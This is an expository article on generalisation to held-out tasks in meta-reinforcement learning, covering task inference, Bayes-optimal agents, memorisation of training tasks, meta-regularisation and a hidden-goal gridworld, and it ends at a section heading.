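# Held-out task generalisation in meta-reinforcement learning: task inference and memorisation of training problems

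## How meta-reinforcement learning works and what a held-out task tests

Meta-reinforcement learning (meta-RL) is a branch of machine learning in which an agent practises on many related problems so that it can learn a new one from little experience. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from nothing on each problem and may need hundreds of thousands of interactions, whereas a meta-RL agent does most of its training in advance. *A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Beck, Vuorio and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the idea with a robot cook. Every kitchen keeps its pots and spices in different places, and a robot that has practised in many kitchens should find its way around a customer's kitchen quickly. A good score in the practice kitchens is weak evidence of that skill, because the robot may have memorised where everything is. Researchers therefore keep some problems out of training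 and score the agent on those.

### Tasks, trials and the objective

In reinforcement learning, an agent observes a state, chooses an action, and receives a numerical reward and the next state. This is usually modelled as a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a distribution over starting states, a reward function, and the dynamics, which give the probability of each next state for every state and action. "Markov" means that those probabilities depend only on the current state and action. An episode is one run from a starting state to a time limit. Its return is the sum of its rewards, with later rewards usually counting for less: G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. The agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy, and the goal of ordinary reinforcement learning is to find the policy with the highest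 expected return in a single MDP.

Meta-RL works with a distribution over MDPs. Each MDP is a *task*, a decision problem with its own rewards and dynamics, which stay fixed while the agent adapts. The tasks normally share their states and actions. The agent learns across the training tasks during *meta-training*. In *meta-testing*, experimenters score the trained agent on *held-out tasks*, which they excluded from meta-training. The *split ratio* is the ratio of training tasks to held-out tasks.

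An agent meets each task for one *trial*, a run of one or more episodes over which it may carry what it has learned. The trial is also the unit of the objective. Suppose a trial has H episodes and the first K are free practice. Meta-training then maximises

J = E[ G(K+1) + … + G(H) ],

the expected sum of the returns in the remaining episodes, averaged over tasks from the distribution. With K = 0 every step counts from the start, and the agent must explore cheaply. A larger K lets it take risks in the practice episodes, as Beck and colleagues point out, since a bad practice episode costs nothing in the objective.

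### Three ways of adapting

The agent in *RL²* (Duan, Schulman and colleagues, 2016) is a recurrent neural network that adapts to a new task through its memory. This memory is a vector of internal activity, called the hidden state, which the network updates at every step using the current state, the last action, the last reward and a flag that marks the end of an episode. The hidden state carries over from one episode to the next within a trial and resets when a new trial begins. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm changes the network's weights slowly, over many trials. The weights stay fixed during a meta-test trial, so the agent must store everything it learns about the new task in the hidden state.

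*Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks* (Finn, Abbeel and Levine, 2017) introduces MAML, which adapts to a task by updating the agent's weights. MAML looks for initial weights θ from which a few gradient steps improve the return substantially. For each training task, the agent collects some episodes with θ and takes an inner step towards higher return, θ′ = θ + α∇J(θ), where α is the step size. It then collects new episodes with θ′. The outer loop adjusts θ to raise the return after the inner step, which requires differentiating through that step. On a held-out task, the agent repeats only the inner step, so it cannot adapt its behaviour until it has finished the episodes that the step requires.

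A third group of methods computes an explicit estimate of the task. In *VariBAD* (Zintgraf, Shiarlis and colleagues, 2019), a recurrent encoder takes the trial so far as input and outputs a probability distribution over a short vector m, which represents the unknown task. A second network, the decoder, is trained to predict the states and rewards of the whole trial from m, including the part that has not happened yet. This training makes m encode whatever distinguishes one task from another. The policy receives the current state and the full distribution over m, so it can behave differently while the estimate is still uncertain. Meta-testing uses only the encoder and the policy. PEARL (Rakelly and colleagues, 2019) also infers such a vector, but it draws one sample from the distribution and acts for a while as if that sample were correct.

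Beck and colleagues expect these designs to fail differently. Gradient steps can in principle improve a policy on any task, including an *out-of-distribution task*, one outside the range or kinds that the training tasks came from. A recurrent network has no such guarantee, since it has only learned to respond to histories like those in training. Over a few episodes, however, the ranking can reverse. In *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, Hoppmann and Scholz (2026) collect results for a simulated cheetah that must run at an unknown target speed. MAML averaged a reward of about −150, against about −25 for RL², VariBAD and a transformer-based agent, and the gap widened by hundreds of points on out-of-distribution tasks. These results are compatible with Beck and colleagues' claim, because a gradient method may eventually learn the task but need more than a few episodes to do so.

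### Acting on a belief about a hidden task

All of these methods fit one description, which Humplik, Galashov and colleagues (2019), in *Meta Reinforcement Learning As Task Inference*, set out in full. Treat the whole trial as a single decision problem whose state has two parts: the ordinary state x, which the agent sees, and the task w, which it does not see and which never changes during the trial. Problems with unseen parts are partially observable MDPs, and theory already gives the form of their best solution. The agent should keep a belief b(w), the probability of each possible task given everything so far. After taking action a in state x and observing reward r and next state x′, it updates by Bayes' rule:

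b′(w) ∝ b(w) × P(x′, r | x, a, w).

The update raises the probability of tasks that made the observation likely and sets the probability of tasks that ruled it out to zero. The agent's policy does not appear in the formula because the agent chose its action without knowing w, so the choice carries no evidence about w. Humplik and colleagues also show that an optimal agent needs only the current state and the belief, so it can discard the rest of the history.

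*Task inference* means using experience within a trial to work out which task the agent is in. VariBAD and PEARL have a dedicated component for this. RL² does not, so any task inference happens in its hidden state. *MATE* (2026) also distinguishes task-inference methods from "black-box" ones, and adds that the ideal belief does not depend on the order of the transitions, whereas most memory networks are sensitive to order.

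The agent also has to act well on its belief. Humplik and colleagues compared their agent with PEARL on a navigation task with a target hidden somewhere on a semicircle. Their agent swept as far along the arc as one episode allowed, then resumed the search from that point in the next episode. PEARL went to one candidate point per episode and picked another if it found nothing. Both agents used evidence from the trial, but the first adapted much faster because it chose movements that ruled out many candidates at once. An agent is *Bayes-optimal* if it gathers information exactly as far as doing so increases the total reward it can expect over the trial.

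Instead of inferring the task, an agent can solve its training tasks by *memorisation*, using knowledge stored in its weights and ignoring the evidence from the trial. Later work on pose prediction defines this failure formally. The agent must still recognise which training task it is facing, so memorisation requires *task leakage*, a cue in the observation or the data that reveals the task without exploration.

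### Two uses of a task identifier

Experimenters tell tasks apart with a *task identifier*, which may be a number, a name, a random seed or a parameter value such as the goal's coordinates. In meta-RL, they use it mainly to keep track of which tasks are for training and which are held out. The agent normally never sees it.

In multi-task reinforcement learning, a neighbouring field, the agent receives the task label as an input. Beck and colleagues regard this as an easier problem because the agent doesn't have to work out which task it faces. If the label is a "one-hot" vector, a row of zeros with a single 1 in the position of the current task, a held-out task puts the 1 in a position that was always zero in training. The network has learned nothing about what that position means, so failure on the task is due to how the label is coded and is little evidence about the agent's ability to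 learn. A more informative label, such as the goal's coordinates, can support transfer, but the agent still doesn't need to explore.

Humplik and colleagues used identifiers in both ways within one project. In their hardest environment, Numpad, a rolling ball must visit tiles on a three-by-three grid in a secret order. For one version of the agent, they first trained a multi-task policy that received the one-hot identifier as input, and kept the internal code it developed for each task. The meta-RL agent itself never received the identifier. In some versions, a separate belief network had to predict it from the trial's history during meta-training, but not at meta-testing. Predicting the identifier helped, though predicting a structured description of the task (the secret order itself) helped more. Unlike that description, an arbitrary identifier does not show which tasks resemble each other.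 The statement that an agent "was trained with task identifiers" is therefore ambiguous, because the agent may have received them as input or only had to predict them.

### Four levers and a serial number

In a small example of this danger, each task is a machine with four levers. One lever pays 1 on every pull and the other three pay nothing. The paying lever is equally likely to be any of the four, and a trial lasts five pulls.

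An agent that doesn't know which lever is good does best by trying the levers in turn and staying with the one that pays. It earns 5 if the first lever it tries is good, 4 if the second is, 3 if the third is and 2 if the fourth is, for an average of 3.5. Now suppose that every machine has a visible serial number. An agent can store the serial number and good lever of each training machine in its weights, and earn 5 on every one of them. The stored list is useless on a new machine. If the agent keeps pulling one lever there, it has a one-in-four chance of earning 5 and otherwise earns nothing, so it averages 1.25, the same as it would by pulling at random.

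| Agent | Training machines | New machines | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searches and ignores the serial number | 3.5 | 3.5 | 0 |
| Recalls the serial number, otherwise keeps to one lever | 5 | 1.25 | 3.75 |
| Recalls the serial number, otherwise searches | 5 | 3.5 | 1.5 |

Wherever a cue allows memorisation, memorising earns more training reward, 5 rather than 3.5. The last two agents behave identically on every training machine, so they earn the same reward. Meta-training therefore doesn't reward the third agent for knowing how to search, and an experimenter who hopes for that agent is relying on luck or on some other pressure, such as a limit on how much the network can store. Covering the serial number prevents the problem by removing the cue. In richer environments, the cue may be a wall texture, a starting position or a quirk in recorded data, and nobody may have noticed it.

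The last column is the *generalisation gap*, the score on training tasks minus the score on held-out tasks. The third agent has a gap of 1.5 but searches perfectly on new machines. A gap therefore shows that the agent has learned something specific to its training tasks. The agent may still be able to infer new tasks, which has to be judged from the held-out score itself.

### Why the split runs over tasks

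Ordinary machine learning tests a model on images it was not trained on, and meta-reinforcement learning similarly needs to test an agent on tasks it was not trained on. Fresh episodes of a training task are not enough, because in the lever example the memorising agent earns 5 on every fresh episode with a familiar machine. Finn and colleagues note that meta-learning treats whole tasks as training examples. In their procedure, the agent adapts on some data from a task, and the outer loop learns from its error on new data from the same task. Fresh episodes of a training task are therefore already part of the training signal, and only a task the outer loop has never used can serve as an unseen example. For the same reason, a dataset of a million episodes on ten tasks contains only ten examples for meta-learning.

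The number of training tasks needed for generalisation depends on the environment. In their simpler environments, Humplik and colleagues trained on 100 tasks and tested on 1,000 others, and found that fewer than 100 training tasks could suffice. In Numpad, they trained on a much larger share of the tasks, 90% of the 704 possible sequences (more than 600), but the agents still did not generalise fully to the rest.

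Researchers also need a third group, the validation tasks. During development they use scores to choose network sizes and learning rates and to decide when to stop training. If those scores come from the test tasks, the test tasks partly shape the final agent, even though no gradient comes from them. Hoppmann and Scholz therefore describe a three-way split, with validation during meta-training and a single test at the end. Numpad had only training and validation tasks, and Humplik and colleagues tuned settings separately for each environment. If the validation tasks guided that tuning, the reported validation scores somewhat overstate the agents' performance on new tasks.

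Held-out tasks can differ from the training tasks by a little or a lot, even when none of them appeared in training. Many experiments use *parametric variation*, in which tasks differ only in a number such as a goal position or a target speed. Others hold out a whole *task family*, a kind of task, such as opening a drawer, that contains many such variations. This choice can determine whether an agent succeeds. The agent in *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2026) came close to perfect scores across variations of single robot-arm skills but failed on five skills that were absent from its training.

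Using the gap also means assuming that the two groups of tasks are equally hard. Lever machines are equally hard by construction, but other tasks may not be. Hoppmann and Scholz warn that rewards from tasks with different reward functions are not comparable even after rescaling, so a gap between easy training tasks and hard held-out ones may come entirely from the difference in difficulty.

### Three checks that a score reflects inference

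A held-out score between chance and perfect could come from task inference, from fixed behaviour that happens to suit many tasks, or from a mixture of the two. Three further measurements help distinguish these explanations.

One can check whether an agent improves within a trial. The lever-searching agent earns on average 0.25 on its first pull, then 0.5, 0.75, 1 and 1. The memorising agent averages 1 on every pull on familiar machines and 0.25 on every pull on new ones. Duan and colleagues ran this check on mazes that the agent saw as first-person images. They trained on 1,000 randomly generated mazes, tested on 1,000 generated separately, and kept the maze and target fixed within each trial. In the small test mazes, the average length of a successful path fell from 52.4 steps in the first episode to 39.1 in the second, and the second path was no longer than the first in 91.7% of mazes.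 That was true of 71.4% of test mazes larger than any used in training. These results come from the best of several training runs, and the agent sometimes forgot where the target was and searched again. Still, it is hard to explain why paths became a quarter shorter in unfamiliar mazes unless the agent carried information across episodes. *METTA* (2026) likewise interprets rapid improvement over adaptation episodes on robot-arm tasks as a sign that the agent uses its memory to infer something about the task.

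A flat curve is less informative because a method such as VariBAD can adapt within its first episode, which leaves little to gain in the second. Performance has to be measured at short enough intervals to detect learning that takes a few steps.

The second check is to remove the agent's history and see whether its score falls. An experimenter can wipe the agent's memory at every step or train a separate agent without memory. Training a separate agent gives the cleaner comparison, because an agent trained with memory may fail after a wipe only because the condition is unfamiliar. On a lever machine with no serial number, an agent without a history cannot beat 1.25, so the other 2.25 points of the searcher's score must come from evidence gathered in the trial. If a memoryless agent does as well as the full one, either the tasks need no adaptation or the agent's current input reveals which task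 it faces.

A fall in the score may not mean that the agent was using its memory to infer the task, since memory has other uses. In the mazes of Duan and colleagues, the agent receives an image but not its position, and a single view may not reveal where it is. Wiping its memory could therefore hurt even an agent that already had the map and the target, and so had no task left to infer. To separate these effects, one can also wipe the memory of an agent that has been told the task and compare the two drops in score.

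The most demanding check compares the agent with an ideal Bayesian learner, which knows the true distribution of tasks and updates its beliefs and acts without error. Duan and colleagues made an approximate version of this comparison on slot-machine problems in which each arm pays out with its own unknown probability, using the Gittins index, a classical near-ideal strategy. With 10 arms and 100 pulls, RL² averaged 83.5, the Gittins index 82.8 and random play 49.9. With 50 arms and 500 pulls, RL² averaged 438.9, the Gittins index 463.7 and random play 249.6, so RL² closed about 88% of the gap between random play and the Gittins index. The same network matched the Gittins index's score when it was trained to imitate that strategy. Evidently the network could hold the necessary information, and the shortfall came from the reinforcement learning used to train it.

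In *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020) compared both the behaviour and the internal states of trained networks with those of ideal agents. On 14 problems with known exact solutions, ten of prediction and four of choosing between two arms, the networks' behaviour was almost indistinguishable from the ideal. The researchers then fitted a mapping between the memory states of the two agents to test whether each could reproduce the other's outputs. The ideal agent reproduced the network's outputs well, but the network did not always reproduce the ideal agent's, probably because the network kept distinctions that do not matter. After three coin flips, for example, the network may store heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads differently, although the ideal agent needs only the counts. The researchers also report on agents with too little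 memory to retain the evidence, which cannot perform optimally.

This is the best evidence that meta-training can produce real inference, but the conditions were favourable. Every episode drew fresh parameters from a continuous range, so there were no recurring machines to memorise and inference was the only way to score. The result doesn't show what would happen with a few hundred fixed tasks and a visible cue.

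Researchers also cannot compute the exact ideal solution for most environments of interest, so they compare agents with an oracle, an agent that knows the task from the start. Zintgraf and colleagues were able to make both comparisons in a small grid world with a hidden goal. The Bayes-optimal agent matched the oracle from the second episode and VariBAD matched it from the third, while an agent that guessed one goal at a time needed six episodes. Even an agent with perfect inference does worse than the oracle in the first episode, because it has to spend time searching for the goal. On the lever machine, the oracle earns 5, and compared with it, an agent that infers perfectly would appear to be 30% below the maximum.

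## Pose prediction: a formal definition of memorisation

The formal account of memorisation comes from supervised meta-learning, in which a network learns from labelled examples and takes no actions. Yin, Tucker and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-Learning without Memorization*, explain it with the problem of predicting an object's orientation. Each task is one object, such as a particular sofa. The network receives a grey-scale image of the sofa and must predict its angle relative to a reference pose. That pose is arbitrary and differs from object to object, so the network can't determine the angle of an unfamiliar sofa from that image alone. It therefore also receives 15 images of the same sofa labelled with their angles, from which it can work out the reference pose.

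With only 50 training objects, the network can do well in training more easily by storing each object's reference pose in its weights. It then recognises the object in the new image and computes the angle without using the 15 examples. The object's appearance identifies the task, as the serial number does on a lever machine. Such a network predicts well on new images of the training objects but fails on new objects. An ordinary overfitted network has memorised individual images, so it predicts poorly even on new images of the training objects.

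### The definition

Let x* be the new image, ŷ* the network's prediction, D the examples supplied for the task, and θ the weights learned in meta-training. Yin and colleagues define complete memorisation as

I(ŷ*; D | x*, θ) = 0.

I(A; B | C) is the conditional mutual information, the average number of bits by which learning B reduces uncertainty about A when C is already known. A value of zero means that, given the image and the weights, the examples carry no information about the prediction, so replacing the sofa's 15 examples with an aeroplane's would not change the prediction.

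Ignoring the examples is harmless if the image alone determines the angle, so memorisation is a fault only when the examples contain information that the network needs. Yin and colleagues compare the information that D carries about the true angle y*, I(y*; D | x*), with the information that D carries about the prediction. Memorisation hurts generalisation when the first is much larger than the second.

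### Tasks that no single answer can satisfy

Tasks are *mutually exclusive* if no single model can solve all of them without using the examples from each task. Rajendran, Irpan and Jang (2020) give a minimal case in *Meta-Learning Requires Meta-Augmentation*. One task labels dogs 0 and cats 1, and another reverses the labels. The correct label for a picture of a dog depends on the task, so the network has to use the examples. Image-classification benchmarks make tasks mutually exclusive by numbering each task's N classes from 1 to N in a new random order, so a memorised number for "dog" is right only one time in N.

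Rajendran and colleagues measured the effect of shuffling class numbers on Mini-ImageNet, a dataset of 100 image classes. They trained MAML to tell five classes apart from one example of each, where chance is 20%. When each class kept the same number, MAML scored 30.2% on held-out classes. Shuffling the numbers within the same groups of classes raised the score to 42.7%, and regrouping the classes as well raised it to 46.0%. The first two conditions used the same groups of classes, so the gain of 12.5 points came from breaking the link between class and number.

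Shuffling is not always possible. Yin and colleagues imagine a system that suggests prescriptions, with each patient as a task. The input is the patient's current symptoms, and the examples are the patient's past responses to medicines. Pairing symptoms with random medicines would destroy the relationship the system is supposed to learn. Without shuffling, the system can memorise its training patients and ignore their past responses. For a new patient, it would then do no better than an ordinary model trained on all patients' pooled data.

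Angles allow a compromise. Rajendran and colleagues add one random offset to every angle in a task, in the examples and the test labels alike. This amounts to giving the object a new reference pose. If the offset ε is independent of the data and recoverable from the labels, it raises the uncertainty about the label by exactly its own entropy:

H(Y′ | X) = H(Y | X) + H(ε).

For instance, four equally likely offsets add two bits of information that the network can get only from the examples. A NeurIPS reviewer of *Meta-Learning Requires Meta-Augmentation* (2020) objected that higher uncertainty cannot be sufficient for generalisation, since purely random labels would also raise uncertainty. The offset works because all the labels in a task share it.

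### Penalising stored information

Yin and colleagues wanted a remedy that doesn't change the tasks. Maximising I(ŷ*; D | x*, θ) directly is impractical because it requires averaging over all possible sets of examples. Their method, *meta-regularisation*, instead trains the network to be accurate while limiting the information that reaches the prediction from the image and the weights, so the network has to get the rest of the information it needs from the examples.

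One version limits the activations, the numbers that pass between layers. An encoder turns the image x* into a noisy code z*, and the rest of the network receives only z* and the examples. The argument has three steps and treats θ as known throughout.

1. Once z* is known, any remaining link between the image and the prediction must run through the examples, which show the same object. Hence I(ŷ*; D | z*) ≥ I(ŷ*; x* | z*).
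2. That remaining link is at least the whole link minus whatever the code retains about the image: I(ŷ*; x* | z*) ≥ I(ŷ*; x*) − I(x*; z*).
3. The term I(x*; z*) is hard to compute, but it cannot exceed the average of KL(q(z* | x*) ‖ r(z*)). Here q is the distribution of codes for a given image, r is a fixed bell curve, and the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far q is from r.

The prediction must therefore depend on D if the divergence is small and I(ŷ*; x*) is large. Training minimises the prediction error plus a penalty of β times the divergence. Low prediction error serves as a proxy for large I(ŷ*; x*), based on the informal argument that accurate predictions must depend on the image.

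The other version limits the weights. Each penalised weight becomes a bell curve with a learned mean μ and spread σ, from which the network draws a value. The quantity to limit is the information that the weights hold about the training tasks' labels and examples, given the test images. A KL divergence again supplies an upper limit, this time between the learned distribution of the weights and a standard bell curve. For one weight it equals

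½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²).

A weight with μ = 0 and σ = 1 is pure noise and adds nothing to the penalty. Storing 50 reference poses requires many weights with definite values, and each adds to the penalty. The penalty covers only the encoder, so the weights that process the examples can be as complex as necessary.

Yin and colleagues also prove a bound for MAML with the weight penalty. For n training tasks with K test examples each, and errors scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the following holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

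new-task error ≤ training error + (√(1/(2(K−1))) + √(1/(2(n−1)))) × √(KL + ln(n(K+1)/δ)).

A smaller divergence tightens the bound, which gives a reason for the penalty. In the pose experiment, however, n is 50 and K is 15, so with δ = 0.05 the added term is 0.90 even when the divergence is zero. The bound therefore guarantees almost nothing at this size, and the case for the method depends on the experiments.

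### Results on fifteen new objects

The pose dataset contains 65 objects from ten classes, with 100 rendered images of each. Yin and colleagues chose 50 objects at random for meta-training and held out the other 15. They tested MAML and a conditional neural process (CNP), a network that compresses the examples into a summary for a predictor to use. A CNP takes no gradient steps at test time, so it resembles agents that adapt through memory.

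Angles run from 0 to 10, and the table gives the mean squared error on held-out objects. If the angles are evenly spread, always predicting 5 gives an error of 8.33.

| Method | Without meta-regularisation | With it, on weights |
|---|---|---|
| CNP | 8.48 | 2.89 |
| MAML | 5.39 | 2.26 |

The plain CNP did no better than that constant answer. Ordinary weight decay, which pulls all weights towards zero, reduced its error only to 6.86. Bayes-by-Backprop, which also treats weights as random but penalises all of them, reached 7.73, so the choice of which weights to penalise evidently matters a great deal.

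Even the best result is rough, since an error of 2.26 corresponds to a typical miss of 1.5 units, or 54 degrees if the scale covers a full turn. Without an oracle that knows the reference pose, it is hard to tell how much of this error comes from poor inference and how much from images that are hard to read. The 50 and 15 objects make up the whole dataset, so any validation objects used to choose the settings must have come from one of those groups.

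The activation penalty was unreliable here, as the network used the examples at some learning rates and memorised at others. Lower training error went with higher error on held-out objects. Yin and colleagues suspect that the encoder recognises the object, works out the angle and passes on only the answer. An angle takes few bits, so the penalty stays small even though the network ignores the examples. The weight penalty prevents this because storing the lookup in the weights takes a lot of information.

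Both versions worked on a simpler problem in which the network had to predict points on a sine curve of unknown height. The input included a one-hot label for the height, which in effect identified the task during training but was random at test time. MAML and the CNP solved the problem easily without the label but memorised when it was included, with errors of 0.46 and 0.91 in one of two settings. The weight penalty reduced these to 0.16 and 0.11 by shrinking the weights attached to the label almost to zero.

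The most direct evidence of memorisation comes from Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 handwritten characters. Yin and colleagues used 1,200 for training and the rest for testing, and gave each character a fixed label. The network had to distinguish 20 characters given one example of each, so chance accuracy was 5%. Plain MAML was right on 99.2% of training cases before it had adapted to any examples, and on 7.8% of held-out cases after adapting. The weight penalty lowered the first figure to 5.0% and raised the second to 83.3%.

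A low score before adaptation doesn't guarantee success on held-out tasks. With five examples per character, another regulariser, TAML, scored only 6.7% before adapting, but it then reached only 67.9% on held-out characters, compared with 94.1% for the weight penalty. Such a result could come from what Rajendran and colleagues call *learner overfitting*, where the network uses the examples but in a way that works only on its training tasks. In their Mini-ImageNet runs with fixed labels, changing the random seed was enough to turn memorisation into learner overfitting.

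*Recombination without composition leads to systematic limits of meta-learned neural networks* (2026) reports a related weakness in transformers. When tested with five examples, a transformer trained with five examples per task answered 71% of new queries correctly, but one trained with 25 examples per task answered only 25% correctly. The accuracy of a transformer trained with 15 examples fell from 88% to 41% when the number of test examples rose from 25 to 40. The extra examples lengthened the input, which may explain the drop. Whatever the cause, a network can depend heavily on its examples and still fail to benefit from more of them.

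### Stronger baselines

MAML memorised much less in later tests. Rajendran and colleagues found that the original MAML baseline for pose had too much weight decay. Removing the weight decay cut the error from 5.39 to 3.74, more than half of the original improvement from meta-regularisation. Adding random offsets then lowered the error to 2.34.

*Improving Generalization in Meta-learning via Task Augmentation* (Yao, Huang and colleagues, 2020) repeated the pose and Omniglot tests with the same kinds of split.

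| Test | Plain MAML | MAML with meta-regularisation |
|---|---|---|
| Pose error, Yin and colleagues | 5.39 | 2.26 |
| Pose error, Yao and colleagues | 2.41 | 2.28 |
| Omniglot accuracy, Yin and colleagues | 7.8% | 83.3% |
| Omniglot accuracy, Yao and colleagues | 87.4% | 89.3% |

The regularised scores are similar in both papers, but the plain MAML scores are far apart. In the pose re-run, the remaining difference is smaller than the margins of error. *Towards Task Sampler Learning for Meta-Learning* (2023) also reports an error of 2.50 for plain MAML with 50 training and 15 test objects. How badly MAML memorises therefore depends on details of training as well as on the tasks. This fits Yin and colleagues' observation that the pose problem has two kinds of solution, and that chance and training dynamics determine which one a run reaches. The comparison by Yao and colleagues does not include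 the CNP, which failed more completely.

Results on fixed-label Mini-ImageNet are more consistent. Plain MAML scored 26.3%, 30.2% and 32.9% in the three papers, all well below the 46.0% achieved with full shuffling. Meta-regularisation raised the score to 43.6% in the original paper but only to 35.0% in the re-run. Yao and colleagues also tried meta-regularisation on drug-activity prediction, with about 4,100 training tasks and 100 held-out ones. The squared correlation between predicted and measured activity, averaged over four groups of test tasks, was 0.278 with meta-regularisation and 0.274 without it.

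### Pushing tasks apart, or adding more

When MAML memorises, its inner step hardly changes the weights, so the adapted weights for different tasks are nearly the same. Pan, Rajak and Shrivastava (2021), in *Meta-Regularization by Enforcing Mutual-Exclusiveness*, therefore reward distance between the adapted weights, relative to the distance between the tasks. On fixed-label Omniglot with 20 characters, the best of six settings raised accuracy from 22.5% to 58.4%, while the other five reached between 24% and 42%. Error was also lower in a preliminary pose-prediction test.

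Pan and colleagues applied the same idea to a memory network's summaries of its examples. With five characters, accuracy rose from 23% to 59%, above the 45% from label shuffling. With ten, it rose from 11% to 26%, below the 32% from shuffling. These figures are probably too high, because they searched for the setting that maximised test accuracy. Distance is also an imperfect target, since two networks can differ in ways that don't help with the task. In the five-character test, a variant that pushed the summaries further apart scored only 41%.

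Another approach is to train on so many tasks that storing them all becomes difficult. In *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026), training error falls steadily with either 10 or 100 tasks, but error on new tasks rises during training with 10 tasks and falls with 100. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) proposes a critical number of tasks, about 7,000 in its setting, above which a transformer never enters the memorising phase. As the number of tasks approaches this threshold from below, the time it takes to memorise them grows ever more steeply.

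*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) casts doubt on such thresholds. Its transformers learned linear regression from 256 or 512 training tasks, enough to generalise throughout 100,000 training steps, but they still kept moving closer to both the memorising and the generalising solutions. The two papers use different problems and very different numbers of tasks, so both results could hold in their own settings. It would be unwise to apply either number to another environment. Good held-out scores midway through training may not last.

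### From images to trials

For a reinforcement learning agent, the current observation o takes the place of the image, the trial's history h takes the place of the examples, and the action a takes the place of the prediction. Complete memorisation becomes

I(a; h | o, θ) = 0.

An agent that reads a familiar machine's serial number and pulls the lever it has stored for that machine fits this definition exactly. The definition also covers agents that adapt through memory, because training these agents involves the same two levels as training MAML, although the inner level is implicit, as Hoppmann and Scholz explain.

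Mutual exclusiveness also applies in meta-reinforcement learning, where tasks are mutually exclusive if the same observation requires different actions in each. Yin and colleagues mention leaving goal information out of the input as one way to achieve this. Object positions or recorded behaviour can still reveal the task, in which case the tasks are no longer mutually exclusive.

They expect memorisation to affect robots that adapt to new environments, but they trained no agents, and some of their tools do not transfer directly. Adding a random constant to every label forces a pose network to use its examples, but adding one to every reward in a fixed-length trial does not force an agent to adapt, because it changes every policy's return equally and the best policy stays the same. A closer equivalent is to rewire the lever machine in each trial, so that the same action pulls a different lever.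 Rewiring a robot's motors would also force adaptation, but it would destroy the movement skills that the tasks share, just as shuffling would ruin the prescriptions. A penalty on weights could also damage those skills if it applies to the part of the network that stores them.

The bound assumes that new tasks come from the same distribution as the training tasks, and the choice of held-out tasks can also break this assumption. *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of OOD Generalization in Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines a separate error for out-of-distribution tasks.

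A positive value of I(a; h | o, θ) is also weaker evidence of task inference in an agent than in a pose network, because an agent's history includes its own actions. Suppose an agent pulls the four levers in a fixed cycle and ignores the rewards. Each action depends on the previous one, so the measure is above zero, yet the agent infers nothing about the task and earns no more than random play. A test for task inference has to check whether the agent responds to the rewards and state changes that distinguish one task from another.

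The largest difference is that a pose network receives its 15 examples whatever it predicts, whereas an agent has to gather its own. Finding the good lever among four takes 2 bits of information. An agent that always pulls the same lever gets 0.81 bits on average from its first pull and nothing from its next four pulls. Its history then contains too little information to identify the good lever, however well it uses it. Meta-regularisation encourages a network to use the data it has, but an agent must also learn to choose actions that produce useful data.

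## Hidden goals on a grid: correct inference from too narrow a set of training tasks

An agent can gather evidence and interpret it correctly, yet still fail on held-out tasks if nothing in its training indicated that such tasks exist. *Improving Generalization in Meta-RL with Imaginary Tasks from Latent Dynamics Mixture* (Lee and Chung, 2021) presents a small gridworld in which this failure is easy to see.

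The agent starts in a corner of a seven-by-seven grid, in which one cell is a hidden goal. At each step it moves one cell or stays put, earning 1 if the step ends on the goal and −0.1 otherwise. A trial consists of four 30-step episodes with the goal in the same place. The agent needs two episodes to visit every cell.

Lee and Chung trained on 18 goal cells, five close to the start and 13 along the two far edges, and held out 27 cells between them. The tasks differ only in reward, whereas a later benchmark, ColorGrid, varies environments and rewards separately.

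Lee and Chung plot the returns as curves without listing the values, but the rules of the grid give the scale. An agent that already knows a goal d steps away earns 30 − 1.1(d − 1) in an episode. The test goals are six steps away on average, so the best possible average return is 24.5. An agent that never finds the goal earns −3.

By the fourth episode, RL² and VariBAD both performed optimally on the training goals. On the test goals, VariBAD failed in most cases, while RL² did well early in meta-training but its return fell as training went on. For comparison, Lee and Chung trained "oracle" versions of both agents on all 45 goals. These oracles still have to search for the goal, unlike an oracle that knows the task from the start.

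### A prior with zeros in it

An ideal Bayesian learner whose prior matches its training assigns probability 1/18 to each training goal and 0 to each test goal. When it finds a training cell empty, that cell's probability drops to 0 and the remaining training cells share the probability equally. After it rules out nine training cells, the other nine have probability 1/9 each. The test cells stay at 0 because Bayes' rule multiplies each old probability by a factor that depends on the evidence, which leaves a probability of 0 unchanged.

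The learner can check all 18 training cells in 22 steps. If they are all empty, it has ruled out every task it considered possible, with 98 steps of the trial left. Bayes' rule then gives 0/0, which does not determine where to look next. The route also crosses three test cells. If the goal is in one of them, the learner receives a reward that no training task could have produced there, and Bayes' rule again gives 0/0.

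Giving the test goals a small total prior probability ε, or ε/27 each, fixes this. Once the learner has found all 18 training cells empty, all unvisited test cells are equally probable, however small ε was. A total probability of one in a million is enough to keep the learner searching, and it barely reduces performance on the training tasks.

Where the calculation would give 0/0, a neural network outputs whatever its weights happen to produce. Lee and Chung point out that the network may encode the unfamiliar task badly, and that even if it encodes the task well, the policy has never been trained to act on that code. The decline of RL² during training fits this account. As the agent came closer to the ideal strategy for 18 goals, it got worse at finding the other 27.

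This failure differs from the complete memorisation defined earlier, in which the agent ignores its history. The observation does not reveal the goal, and the goal changes between trials, so an agent that ignored its history could not have performed optimally on the training goals. RL² and VariBAD must therefore have used the evidence, but they had also stored in their weights a list of places worth searching.

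A low score on the test goals doesn't distinguish the two failures. Erasing the agent's history while it performs the training tasks would distinguish them, because only an agent that searches would then do worse. The remedies also differ, since forcing an agent to use its history has no obvious benefit if it already does so and has merely learned too short a list of possible goals.

### One output for each training goal

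In the gridworld version of VariBAD, the decoder that predicts rewards from the task vector m has one output for each of the 18 training goals, and each output learns to give the probability that its goal is the right one. The architecture therefore has no output for any other goal, and training only pushes the encoder to store information that helps to tell those 18 apart.

These outputs can't be the whole explanation, since RL² has no such decoder and also fails. Lee and Chung's own method uses a single-output decoder that takes any cell together with m and predicts the reward there. The method also hides part of the decoder's input, and without that step it did only slightly better than RL².

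### Imaginary tasks from mixed beliefs

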